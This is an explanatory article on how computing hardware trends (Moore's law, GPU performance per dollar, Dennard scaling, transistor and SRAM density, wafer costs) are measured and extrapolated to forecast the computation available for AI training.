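# Extrapolating computing hardware trends to forecast AI progress

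## What is being extrapolated, and why it matters for AI

Hardware extrapolation means measuring how fast computers have improved over some past period and assuming that the same rate will continue for years. Chip companies have done this for decades, mostly using Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors (tiny electrical switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. AI forecasters do it too, because AI systems use a great deal of computation, and the price of computation limits how large a system anyone can afford to build.

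Many forecasts of AI progress assume that the amount of computation a dollar buys will keep growing at roughly its recent rate. Whether that assumption is safe depends on what is growing and why.

### Operations, and why AI needs so many

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures speed. The difference is the same as that between kilometres and kilometres per hour.

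An AI system's core operation is multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) and vectors (lists of numbers), as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues note in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). A language model is largely a collection of such matrices, and the numbers in them are its parameters. To process a token (a word or part of a word), the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two FLOP.

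Training, the process that sets the parameters, takes more computation. The computer runs the model on a piece of text, compares the model's predictions with the real continuation, and works back through the matrices to find how each parameter should change. The backward step takes about twice as many operations as the forward one, so training needs about six FLOP per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

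Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) estimates that one high-end graphics card, the Nvidia GeForce RTX 3090, can perform 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year at full speed. The training run in the example would need about 5,500 of these cards running for a year. Training Grok 3, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took as much computation as about 420,000 of them could perform in a year.

Developers pay for more computation because models trained with more of it have tended to be better. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Among models from the same developer and period, ten times the training computation was associated with about 2.2 times the odds of a correct answer, which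 corresponds to a score of about 69% instead of 50%. Using a regression, they attributed 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to computation.

Computation and scores are less closely linked away from the frontier. Across all 809 models, computation explained only 32% of the variation in scores, and the rest came from better methods, differences between developers and the peculiarities of individual models. Among the major developers, the computation needed to reach one fairly low score fell 50-fold over the period. Better hardware is therefore one of several routes to better AI, though progress at the frontier has been hard to achieve without more computation. The study covers only the computation used in training, not what newer models use to reason through an answer.

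### From dollars to operations

How much computation a developer can use depends on three quantities:

computation used = money spent on hardware × operations per dollar × utilisation

This is true by definition. It includes no theory of AI, so it cannot be used to predict how useful the computation is. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates the amount of computation from its usefulness. Hardware price-performance determines how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how much model performance those operations produce. Hardware trends bear only on the number of operations per dollar.

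Price-performance is the number of operations per second that one dollar of purchase price buys, adjusted for inflation. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks it for graphics processing units (GPUs), which have thousands of simple arithmetic units working in parallel and are now the main hardware for AI. The figure depends on the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses for each number. Our World in Data uses FP32, a 32-bit format that holds about seven decimal digits. The same chip is usually faster in a shorter, less precise format, so its price-performance is higher.

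Price-performance measures speed per dollar, while cost per operation also depends on how long the hardware runs and how much its electricity costs. Nvidia's H100, for several years the standard AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in a 16-bit format. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, puts its 2023 price at $30,000, which works out to about 33 billion FLOP/s per dollar. If the chip runs for four years, each dollar of its price buys about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations at peak speed, or 1.7 × 10¹⁸ if the chip achieves 40% of its peak. If it draws 700 watts throughout, at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds about $2,450, and a quintillion (10¹⁸) useful operations cost about 64 cents. At that price, the training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cost nearly $4 million in chips and electricity, before servers, networks, buildings or staff.

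The 40% in that calculation is the utilisation, the share of peak speed that a real workload achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and software adds further delays. Engineers estimate it by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the FLOP each token needs, then dividing by the hardware's peak speed. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 reached 38 to 43% on clusters of H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). A more recent training run on Nvidia's newer B300 chips reached 21%, or 18% counting the slow periods after restarts, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

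Utilisation gets less attention than the other two factors, but low utilisation can cancel much of a gain in peak speed. The B300 in the Beam run had a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, more than twice that of an H100. At 21% utilisation it delivered about 470 trillion, against roughly 400 trillion for each H100 that trained Llama 3.1. A forecaster who looked only at the specification sheets would have expected a much larger gain. The two runs used different models and software, so the chip alone does not explain the shortfall.

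### Growth rates, and how they combine

Forecasters express growth either as a yearly percentage or as a doubling time, the number of years that a quantity growing at a constant rate takes to double. If g is the yearly growth rate, then

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take growth of 41% a year, which is what Del Sozzo and colleagues found for the 16-bit speed per dollar of Nvidia's datacentre GPUs. The doubling time is 0.693 / 0.344, or about two years. In the other direction, a doubling time of three years means growth by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 26% a year. The two rates may not sound far apart, but over ten years the first multiplies a quantity by about 31 and the second by about 10.

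Because the identity is a product, the growth factors of its parts also multiply. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown 5× per year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5× per year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives growth of about 1.4× per year in computation per dollar, which is close to the 1.49× per year that Epoch AI reports separately for chip performance per dollar since 2023.

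Most of the growth has therefore come from spending. If a dollar had bought the same amount of computation every year while budgets rose as they did, training computation would have grown 3.5-fold a year instead of fivefold. After five years, it would have been more than 500 times its starting level, but only about a sixth of what it actually reached. A forecast can therefore be right about chips and still fail because it is wrong about budgets. Errors in the two can also cancel out, making a forecast of the total look sound even though both parts were wrong.

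Hardware still matters, because spending cannot grow 3.5-fold a year for long. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $28 trillion in ten years, close to the yearly output of the United States. Once budgets grow only as fast as the economy, nearly all further growth in computation has to come from cheaper operations or better use of the chips.

### Four trends that go by one name

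People who say that "Moore's law" will drive AI progress may mean any of four trends: the number of transistors on a chip, the speed of a chip, the number of operations a dollar buys, or the world's total computing capacity. These have grown at different rates and for different reasons.

A chip's speed depends on how designers use its transistors as well as on how many it has. In Nvidia's latest generation, speed grew much more than the transistor count. The Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors, about 62% more than the GB300 before it, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. It performs 50 quadrillion operations per second in a 4-bit format, against up to 10 quadrillion for the previous Blackwell generation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). That fivefold difference overstates the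 gain a little, because late Blackwell chips were faster than early ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues list about 14 quadrillion for the B300, the GPU inside the GB300, which makes the gain about 3.6-fold.

A faster chip also does not necessarily make operations cheaper, because the chip itself may cost more. Epoch AI compares the GB300 with Nvidia's P100 of 2016. The newer chip is roughly 200 times as fast, after correcting for the length of the number format, and costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars, so its performance per dollar is about 37 times as high. Using 200 in the identity would overstate the computation available for a given budget by a factor of more than five.

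Total capacity can grow without any improvement in the chips if buyers order more of them. Something close to this happened in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was then growing roughly sixfold a year, but it found that average performance per dollar was nearly flat from 2023 to mid-2024. A forecaster who read the sixfold growth as a trend in technology would have mistaken a surge in spending for technical progress. Growth in the capacity sold has since slowed to about 2.5× per year.

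### Moore's forecasts

Moore's law began as a narrow forecast about the first of these trends. Gordon Moore, then director of research at the early chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, based it on manufacturing cost. Putting more components on one chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, so each becomes cheaper. Past some point, though, a crowded chip is so likely to contain a defect that the cost per component rises again. At any given time, there is therefore a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put that number at 50 and observed that it had been doubling about every year. If the doubling continued, the number would reach 65,000 by 1975.

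Moore drew his line through five data points, for the years 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's entry *1965*. The doubling he forecast was in the number of components at minimum cost, not in speed. He did remark in passing that smaller structures could run faster for the same power per unit area, an idea that engineers later worked out as Dennard scaling.

Over the next ten years, the count did keep doubling about once a year. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore divided the roughly 65,000-fold increase since 1959 into three sources to see whether the trend could continue. Larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of about 32, for a combined factor of 640. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface on isolation and wiring.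 He saw no obstacle in the near future to larger chips or finer lines, but he thought cleverness could add perhaps only another factor of four, because the newest memory designs already packed their components almost as tightly as possible.

He concluded that by the end of the decade the count would double about every two years instead of every year. A 65,000-fold increase is 16 doublings in 16 years, and between six and seven of them came from cleverness. The other two sources alone would have doubled the count about every 1.7 years.

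The forecast was mostly accurate. In his *Keynote Transcript* (2003), Moore said that he had the new slope about right but had put the bend five years too late. The dense memories he was counting on proved unreliable, and growth slowed almost at once. He also said that the popular version of his law, a doubling every 18 months, was not his. That figure came from an Intel colleague and referred to processor performance, which is a different trend.

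The 1975 paper is still a good model for examining a hardware trend. A straight line through past data gives a rate but no reason to expect it to continue. Moore foresaw the slowdown because he had asked what produced the growth and found that the largest source was nearly exhausted. The method's weakness is that it depends on correctly judging the limit of each source. In the same 2003 talk, Moore recalled once thinking that chip makers would never print lines much finer than one micrometre, and later that a quarter of a micrometre would be the limit. Engineers got past both limits by finding ways around the obstacles he had in mind.

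The price of an operation on an AI chip has also fallen because of several mechanisms working together. A forecaster can extend the past rate of decline only as far as those mechanisms last or engineers find replacements.

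## How fast the cost of an operation has fallen

The number of operations a dollar buys has doubled about every year according to some published estimates, and every five years according to others. The studies cover different hardware and periods, count different kinds of operation and use different prices.

### From hand calculation to personal computers

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), a study in economic history, provides the longest series. It covers the speeds and costs of 253 ways of computing, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. One unit of computing power is the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers by hand in seven seconds and multiply them in 80.

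No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so he linked several. He used addition times for devices up to about 1944, formulas that combine arithmetic speed with memory for the early electronic computers, and benchmark programs for later ones. His costs include operating expenses as well as the price of the machine, so they are closer to cost per operation than to price-performance.

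Between 1850 and 2006, the cost of a given amount of computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion. Almost all of this decline happened after the mid-1940s. Computing with a typical device from 1900 to 1939 cost only about a fifth as much as doing the same computation by hand.

Nordhaus reports logarithmic growth rates, which are lower than ordinary yearly percentages when growth is fast. In ordinary terms, computations per dollar grew about 45% a year from 1945 to 1980, doubling every 1.9 years, and about 90% a year after 1980, doubling every 1.1 years. But growth was only about 24% a year from 1975 to 1985, then about 110% a year over the next decade. A forecaster in 1985 who extended the previous ten years would have expected roughly a ninefold gain by 1995, while Nordhaus's estimates show a gain of about 1,700-fold. He could not establish what caused the slow period.

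A chain of different tests could drift away from real performance over so many years. To check, a colleague of Nordhaus ran 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a personal computer. It was 470 billion times as fast as hand calculation, compared with 410 billion in the index, a small gap over such a range. The choice of benchmark still matters over shorter periods. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar grew 86% a year according to the index, but 68% according to a benchmark based on ordinary office programs.

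Other long series look similar. *Trends in the cost of computing* (AI Impacts, 2015) compared four of them. It found that since the 1940s, instructions per second per dollar had grown tenfold about every five years, and FLOP/s per dollar every 7.7 years (a doubling every 2.3 years). The agreement between the series is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the four rely largely on the same early dataset.

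An AI Impacts follow-up covering roughly 2011 to 2017 also found a slowdown. The price-performance of the cheapest 32-bit hardware was improving tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or doubling every three to five years. Over the previous quarter of a century, price-performance had grown tenfold about every four years.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, date the slowdown later, to the mid-2010s. After allowing for new types of chip and for cloud computing, they found that the cost of computation fell rapidly until then and has fallen more slowly since. A series that follows one kind of hardware can miss progress if users are moving to another kind, as happened in AI with the move to GPUs.

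### Graphics processors, 2006 to 2025

Early measurements showed that the price of GPU computation was falling at different rates for different operations. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) matched the speeds of 352 GPU models with 38,138 prices, apparently from online retailers, and tracked the cheapest hardware on sale. For 32-bit operations, the number per dollar was on course to grow tenfold in 17 years, doubling every five years. The doubling took about three years for 16-bit operations, and about a year and a half for 16-bit multiply-and-add operations on tensor cores, units in newer Nvidia GPUs that multiply small matrices in one step.

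AI Impacts suspected that the 16-bit rate was partly a "catching up" effect, as designers gave more of each chip to 16-bit arithmetic. In the 32-bit format, manufacturers' release prices implied a tenfold gain in 12.5 years rather than 17, and a difference in starting dates explained only part of the gap. Retail prices also rose in 2017, probably because cryptocurrency miners were buying GPUs, so operations became more expensive for a while even though the chips had not got worse.

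In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI published a broader estimate. They merged two datasets into one of 470 GPU models from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, released between 2006 and 2021. They then divided each model's peak 32-bit speed by its price and fitted an exponential trend. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72 years), or grew about 33% a year.

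They also looked at narrower groups of GPUs. Price-performance doubled every 2.07 years for 26 models that AI researchers had used, but with so few models the interval ran from 1.54 to 3.13 years. They thought part of the difference came from laboratories choosing better GPUs over time, rather than from the GPUs themselves improving faster. The models with the best price-performance in each month improved more slowly, doubling every 2.95 years. They gave little weight to the much faster trend AI Impacts had found for tensor cores, because by their count it rested on nine data points.

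Most large AI models run on datacentre chips, which are only a small part of such a dataset. Del Sozzo and colleagues therefore studied 102 Nvidia datacentre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. They took peak speeds mainly from Nvidia's documents and fitted a separate exponential trend to each quantity. Only 68 of the 102 GPUs have a price in their dataset, because Nvidia typically announces no official price for its top datacentre chips and large customers negotiate their own.

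Speed in a 16-bit format grew 62.3% a year, doubling every 1.4 years. Launch prices, which range from $1,300 to $55,000 in the dataset, grew 14.8% a year. Dividing the first growth factor by the second gives 1.623 / 1.148 = 1.41, which matches the 41% annual growth in speed per dollar that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured directly. Measured in doublings, rising prices offset a little over a quarter of the gain in speed.

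The speed of each year's fastest GPU grew 68.7% a year, but its price grew 22.7% a year, so speed per dollar grew about three percentage points more slowly than it did across the whole range of GPUs.

Two hardware changes steepen the 16-bit trend. Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the study uses 32-bit speeds for the older chips. From 2017 it uses tensor cores wherever a chip has them. In a 32-bit format, speed per dollar grew 31.3% a year, close to the 33% in Epoch AI's 2022 study, although the later chips in the 32-bit trend also use tensor cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the rates they found will continue, because they expect diminishing returns from steps such as shortening the number format.

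### What AI companies paid, 2023 to 2025

All of these GPU trends treat a model that sold a thousand units the same as one that sold a million. In August 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate that weights each chip by the money buyers spent on it. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it calculated

performance per dollar = Σ (speed × bits × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

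where Σ means adding up over all 24 chips in the data. Speed is the chip's peak number of operations per second, and bits is the length of the number format in which it reaches that speed. Prices are estimates of what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars.

Multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each number removes most of the apparent gain from shorter formats. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers can typically perform 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The product is 16,000 trillion bit-operations per second in both cases, so a manufacturer cannot double it just by advertising the 8-bit figure.

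The adjustment works only if halving the number of bits doubles the speed, but on Nvidia's newest chips the speed rises by more than that. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the B300 at 2,250 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format and 14,000 trillion in a 4-bit format. Multiplying each speed by its number of bits gives scores of 36,000 and 56,000 trillion. Epoch AI's figures for the GB300, which contains the same GPU, fit the higher score. Some of the measured progress therefore benefits only workloads that can use 4-bit numbers.

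The fitted trend has performance per dollar growing 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), which doubles it every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3). But it rose only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year.

Comparing individual chips helps explain the jump. Epoch AI measures performance per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price, which is set to 1. At the end of 2023, the older A100 stood at 0.65 and the H100 at 0.82. The H100 was roughly three times as fast as the A100 but cost about two and a half times as much, so companies that switched to it got only about a quarter more performance per dollar. The H100's performance per dollar then rose slowly as its estimated price fell from $30,000 to $26,000. The first widely sold Blackwell chip, the GB200, reached about 1.75, and its successor, the GB300, reached 2.3.

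Blackwell chips made up about 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and nearly 80% a year later. Much of the doubling came from this switch to a new generation. Once most buyers have switched, the average can rise only if the new chips get cheaper or a newer generation arrives. Epoch AI's figures imply that it rose only two or three percent between the third and fourth quarters of 2025.

The 49% estimate is therefore sensitive to how the trend line is drawn. Growth from the first quarter to the last was about 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because most of the rise came between two flatter stretches. Counting the GB300 at its 16-bit speed would lower the 40% to roughly 30%, about the same as the older 32-bit trends. The confidence interval reflects scatter in twelve quarterly averages, so it cannot show whether those three years, with one change of hardware generation in the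 middle, are typical of a longer period.

### Price and production cost

Google's TPU v6e, a chip that Google designs for its own AI work, has the best performance per dollar in Epoch AI's data. It scores 5.9 on the scale where an H100 scores 1, more than twice the GB300's score. Google's and Nvidia's prices cover different things, so this gap does not mean that Google's technology is twice as good.

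Google pays the production cost of its TPUs plus a margin to Broadcom, rather than a market price. Broadcom is the chip company that handles the TPUs' physical design and arranges their production, as Epoch AI explains in its notes on chip sales. Nvidia's customers pay a much larger margin to Nvidia.

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates Nvidia's gross margin on the chip at about 80%, so the price is about five times the production cost. Memory accounts for $2,900 of that cost, and advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory chips into one unit, accounts for $1,100. The processor silicon accounts for less than 15% of the cost.

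Nvidia does not publish these costs. To estimate them, Epoch AI gave each uncertain input a plausible range and sampled from those ranges many times. It assumed, for example, that between 40% and 70% of the processor dies work, and that between 65% and 95% of the finished packages work. A failed package wastes the working dies and memory inside it. The estimate leaves out research and development costs, which Nvidia has to recover from its margin.

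Priced at production cost, a B200 would score about nine on the same scale, well above the TPU v6e. The comparison favours Nvidia somewhat, since Google's price still includes Broadcom's margin, but it suggests that the TPU's advantage comes mostly from pricing.

Outside customers cannot get TPUs at Google's cost either. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts on-demand rental of a TPU v6e at $2.70 an hour, or nearly $24,000 for a year of continuous use. Epoch AI's figures imply that Google pays roughly $4,000 for the chip. The rent also covers servers, electricity, buildings and staff, so the difference is not all profit.

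A forecaster has to consider profit margins separately from technology. If competition cut Nvidia's gross margin from 80% to 50%, the price of a chip would fall from five times its production cost to twice, and performance per dollar would rise 2.5-fold without any improvement in the hardware. At the 2022 study's rate, technical progress would take more than three years to produce the same gain. Such a margin cut could happen only once, however, and a shortage could raise prices instead.

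### Why the estimates differ

The table converts the main results to the same units.

| Study | Hardware and period | What it counts per dollar | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Computers, 1945–1980 | Standard computations | 45% | 1.9 years |
| Nordhaus | Computers, 1980–2006 | Standard computations | 90% | 1.1 years |
| AI Impacts | Cheapest GPUs on sale, 2011–2020 | 32-bit operations | 15% | 5.1 years |
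| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPU models, 2006–2021 | 32-bit operations | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia datacentre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit operations | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia datacentre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit operations | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | Operations × bits | 49% | 1.7 years |

Estimates from the GPU studies depend heavily on the number format and the treatment of tensor cores. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that 16-bit speed per dollar grew 30% a year, while Del Sozzo and colleagues found 41%. Epoch AI had analysed tensor cores separately from ordinary arithmetic units, while Del Sozzo's group fitted one trend line to both, arguing that they compete for the same space on the chip. A single line shows what happened to a buyer who moved to tensor cores as soon as they appeared, and separate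 lines come closer to the progress within each kind of unit. Huang's law, a popular claim about Nvidia's progress, gives a much faster rate partly because it compares 16-bit speeds on old chips with 4-bit speeds on new ones.

Inflation makes a smaller difference. Del Sozzo and colleagues don't adjust prices for inflation. US consumer prices rose about 2.5% a year over the period they studied, so their 41% becomes about 44% in constant dollars. Epoch AI's 49% is already adjusted, and would be 45% otherwise.

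Most of the recent studies count only the price of the chip, but a chip needs a server around it. In one breakdown cited by Epoch AI, a complete server with eight H100s sells for about 38% more than the chips inside it. If that percentage stayed constant, it would not change how fast the cost falls, but if the other parts get cheaper more slowly than the chips, the cost of the whole system falls more slowly too. Nordhaus saw the same problem in personal computers. In late 2005, a Dell computer that cost $809 contained a $218 processor, and the other $591 went to disks, software, a case and assembly.

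All the GPU estimates also use peak speed. Nvidia's published figures are based on a clock speed that the chip can sustain only briefly, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out. The trend is unaffected if utilisation stays constant, but when utilisation falls, as in the B300 training run described earlier, peak speed overstates the progress.

Peak speed can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a new index for inference (running finished models) that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its peak 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures describe total capacity, not capacity per dollar.

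### Ten years at different rates

Over ten years, the amount of computation a dollar buys would grow about 17-fold if it doubled every 2.46 years, and about 54-fold if it grew 49% a year. Computation that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $60 million at the slower rate and $19 million at the faster one.

The uncertainty within the newer estimate is even larger. Epoch AI's interval runs from 36% to 66% a year, which gives a ten-year gain of about 22-fold at the low end and about 159-fold at the high end.

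For a ten-year forecast, the slower rate is the better starting point. It comes from 15 years of data covering several generations of chips, and the 32-bit results for datacentre GPUs nearly match it. The 49% rate better describes what AI companies have recently got for their money, but it depends heavily on one change of chip generation and partly on one chip's 4-bit speed.

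## Smaller transistors and the end of faster single cores

Shrinking transistors is the oldest way to make computation cheaper. Until the mid-2000s, each round of shrinking let chip makers fit more transistors on the same area of silicon and run each one faster, without increasing the chip's power use. The speed gains then ended within a few years. Transistors are still shrinking, but more slowly, and it is unclear how much the cost per transistor is still falling.

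### Dennard scaling

A transistor uses power mainly when it switches, because each switch has to charge a small capacitance (the capacity of the transistor and its wires to hold electric charge). Hennessy (2020) gives the relation as

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

where frequency is the number of switches per second. In 1974, the IBM engineer Robert Dennard described what happens if engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k and lower its voltage by the same factor. The area that holds charge falls by k², but the insulation also gets thinner by k, so capacitance falls by k overall. The transistor can switch k times as fast. Its power is then

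(1/k) × (1/k)² × k = 1/k²

of what it was. Since k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, the power per unit area stays the same.

Chip makers typically aimed for a k of about 1.4 in each generation. A chip of the same size then had twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, so it could do about 2.8 times as much switching per second on the same power.

### Why voltage stopped falling

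Dennard scaling depends on lowering the voltage, but engineers could not keep doing this because transistors leak current. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. Below the threshold it should block current, but a few electrons always have enough thermal energy to get through. If engineers lower the operating voltage, they also have to lower the threshold, or the transistor switches too slowly. Each time they lower the threshold by 60 to 100 millivolts, the leakage increases about tenfold.

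Leakage current was too small to matter while transistors were large. Supply voltages fell from 5 volts to just under 1 volt in 20 years, according to the textbook chapter *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026). Because the energy of each switch depends on the square of the voltage, this drop alone cut that energy about 25-fold. By around 2004, engineers could not lower the voltage much further and still make dependable chips. The insulation under the gate had also become so thin that electrons were leaking through it.

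With a fixed voltage, the power of each transistor becomes (1/k) × 1 × k = 1, so shrinking it does not reduce its power. Power per unit area then grows by a factor of k², which means it doubles each generation. If designers stop raising the frequency, it still grows by a factor of k, or about 40% per generation. All of that power turns into heat, and a fan can remove only a limited amount. Intel's first 32-bit processors used about 2 watts, while a recent server processor uses 270 watts on a chip about 2.5 cm across, which is near the limit for air cooling.

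Designers responded by holding the clock speed (the rate at which a processor steps through its work) almost constant. According to Preshing's *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012), Intel cancelled its latest single-core project in May 2004 to concentrate on multi-core chips. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) also identifies power as the main reason clock speeds stalled.

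Thompson (2020) extrapolates the old trend in clock speeds, which rose from 25 megahertz in 1985 to 3 gigahertz in 2002. At the same rate, a processor in 2018 would have run at about 270 gigahertz, but an actual processor that year had six cores running at 4 gigahertz.

### Growth in single-core performance

The 2026 chapter is from a standard textbook that John Hennessy and David Patterson began in 1989. Figures from this chapter and the previous edition, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019), show a long slowdown in the growth of processor speed. The figures are based on the SPEC integer benchmarks, a set of ordinary programs that mostly run one step after another.

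| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 22–25% | 3–3.5 years |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 6 years |
| Since 2015, 2019 edition | 3.5% | 20 years |
| Since 2015, 2026 edition | 9% | 8 years |

Between 1986 and 2003, clock speeds rose almost 40% a year. Doing more work in each clock cycle improved performance by about another 9% a year. Designers made processors start several instructions at once and guess which instructions would come next, so the hardware did not have to wait. A wrong guess wastes energy because the processor has to throw away the work and start again, so this method also became less practical once power became the limit.

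The later figures probably overstate single-core performance, because the fastest results since 2007 have come from software that automatically spreads parts of a program over several cores. The two editions also give different figures for the years since 2015, and the later one has more years of data. A growth rate measured over two or three years can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

A forecaster in 2003 had 17 years of steady growth to extrapolate from. Another 15 years at 52% a year would have made processors more than 500 times as fast, but the rates in the table make them only about 11 times as fast. The forecaster would have been wrong to treat the 52% as one trend, because most of it depended on voltage reductions that were about to end.

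Growth in performance per dollar also slowed. Thompson's figures put it at 48% a year from 1994 to 2004, 29% from 2004 to 2008 and 8% from 2008 to 2013. AI escaped most of this slowdown because its calculations can run on thousands of simple units at once, so it could keep using extra transistors after individual transistors stopped getting much faster.

### Transistor density

Chip makers name each generation of manufacturing technology, called a process or node, after a length such as "3 nm", but the length no longer corresponds to any part of the transistor. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* calls the names marketing and recommends looking at three physical distances instead: the spacing between neighbouring gates (gate pitch), the spacing between the finest wires (metal pitch), and the height of the standard cells from which designers assemble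 a circuit. Gate pitch and cell height largely determine how many transistors fit in a square millimetre.

Even density is hard to determine, because analysts calculate it for different mixtures of cells. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* reports estimates from TechInsights, which takes chips apart to analyse them. TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density Impacted by BSPDN* (2025) gives lower figures for the same processes. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, has the densest process of the three in the table.

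| Process | TechInsights estimate, million transistors per mm² | TrendForce figure, million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 | 313 | 236 |
| Intel 18A | 238 | 184 |
| Samsung SF2 | 231 | – |

Finished chips can also fall short of the calculated density. For TSMC's 5 nm process, introduced in 2020, analysts assumed 171 million transistors per square millimetre. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* found an average of 134 million on an Apple chip, and no other chip it checked reached 171 million. It concluded that the assumed density was wrong.

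Density grew about 1.8-fold by 2025, whether we compare the higher figures with each other or the lower ones. Comparing 134 with 313 would overstate the gain because it mixes a lower figure with a higher one. A 1.8-fold gain means density doubled about every six years. Historically, it grew about 35% a year, according to *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*, which doubles it in a little over two years.

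TSMC reports even smaller gains for its latest process, N2. Lapedus, in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, writes that N2 gives at least 1.15 times the chip density of the 3 nm process, with either 15% more speed or 30% less power. TSMC began making 3 nm chips in volume around 2023 and N2 chips in 2025. At 15% per step, density would take more than a decade to double. The power saving may matter more to AI companies, since power limits how fast a chip can run.

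AI chips are not the first to use new manufacturing processes. According to TechInsights' *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison*, the first 2 nm products include a laptop processor from Intel and a phone processor from Samsung, but no datacentre AI chips.

### The stall in SRAM

A processor also needs fast memory close to its arithmetic units. This memory, called SRAM, usually uses six transistors to store each bit, and it has almost stopped shrinking. The transistors in each cell have to match closely, and random differences between them matter more as the transistors get smaller.

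TSMC's densest SRAM cell had an area of 0.021 square micrometres at 5 nm, and its main 3 nm process, N3E, did not shrink it. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A* gives a smaller area of 0.0175 square micrometres for N2, but Lapedus, reporting later from the conference where TSMC presented the design, gives 0.021, the same as at 5 nm. SRAM density still rose about 10% with N2, to 38.1 million bits per square millimetre (TSMC gives about 38 million), partly because TSMC reduced the supporting circuitry around the cells.

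Denser logic (the circuits that do the calculating) shrinks a chip less when the SRAM (on-chip memory) does not also get denser. Suppose each takes up half of a chip's area. If the logic becomes twice as dense and the SRAM does not change, the chip shrinks by only a quarter, and its overall density rises by a third.

### Does a transistor still get cheaper?

Denser transistors are cheaper only if the price of the silicon rises more slowly than the density. Chip makers process silicon in round wafers, each of which holds many chips, so

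cost per transistor = wafer price / working transistors per wafer

*Defying Moore*, an article on the economics of AI chips, gives estimates for four processes relative to 12 nm. The last row in the table is the article's wafer price multiplied by its area.

| | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer price | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Area per transistor | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
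| Cost per transistor, as published | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Wafer price × area | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

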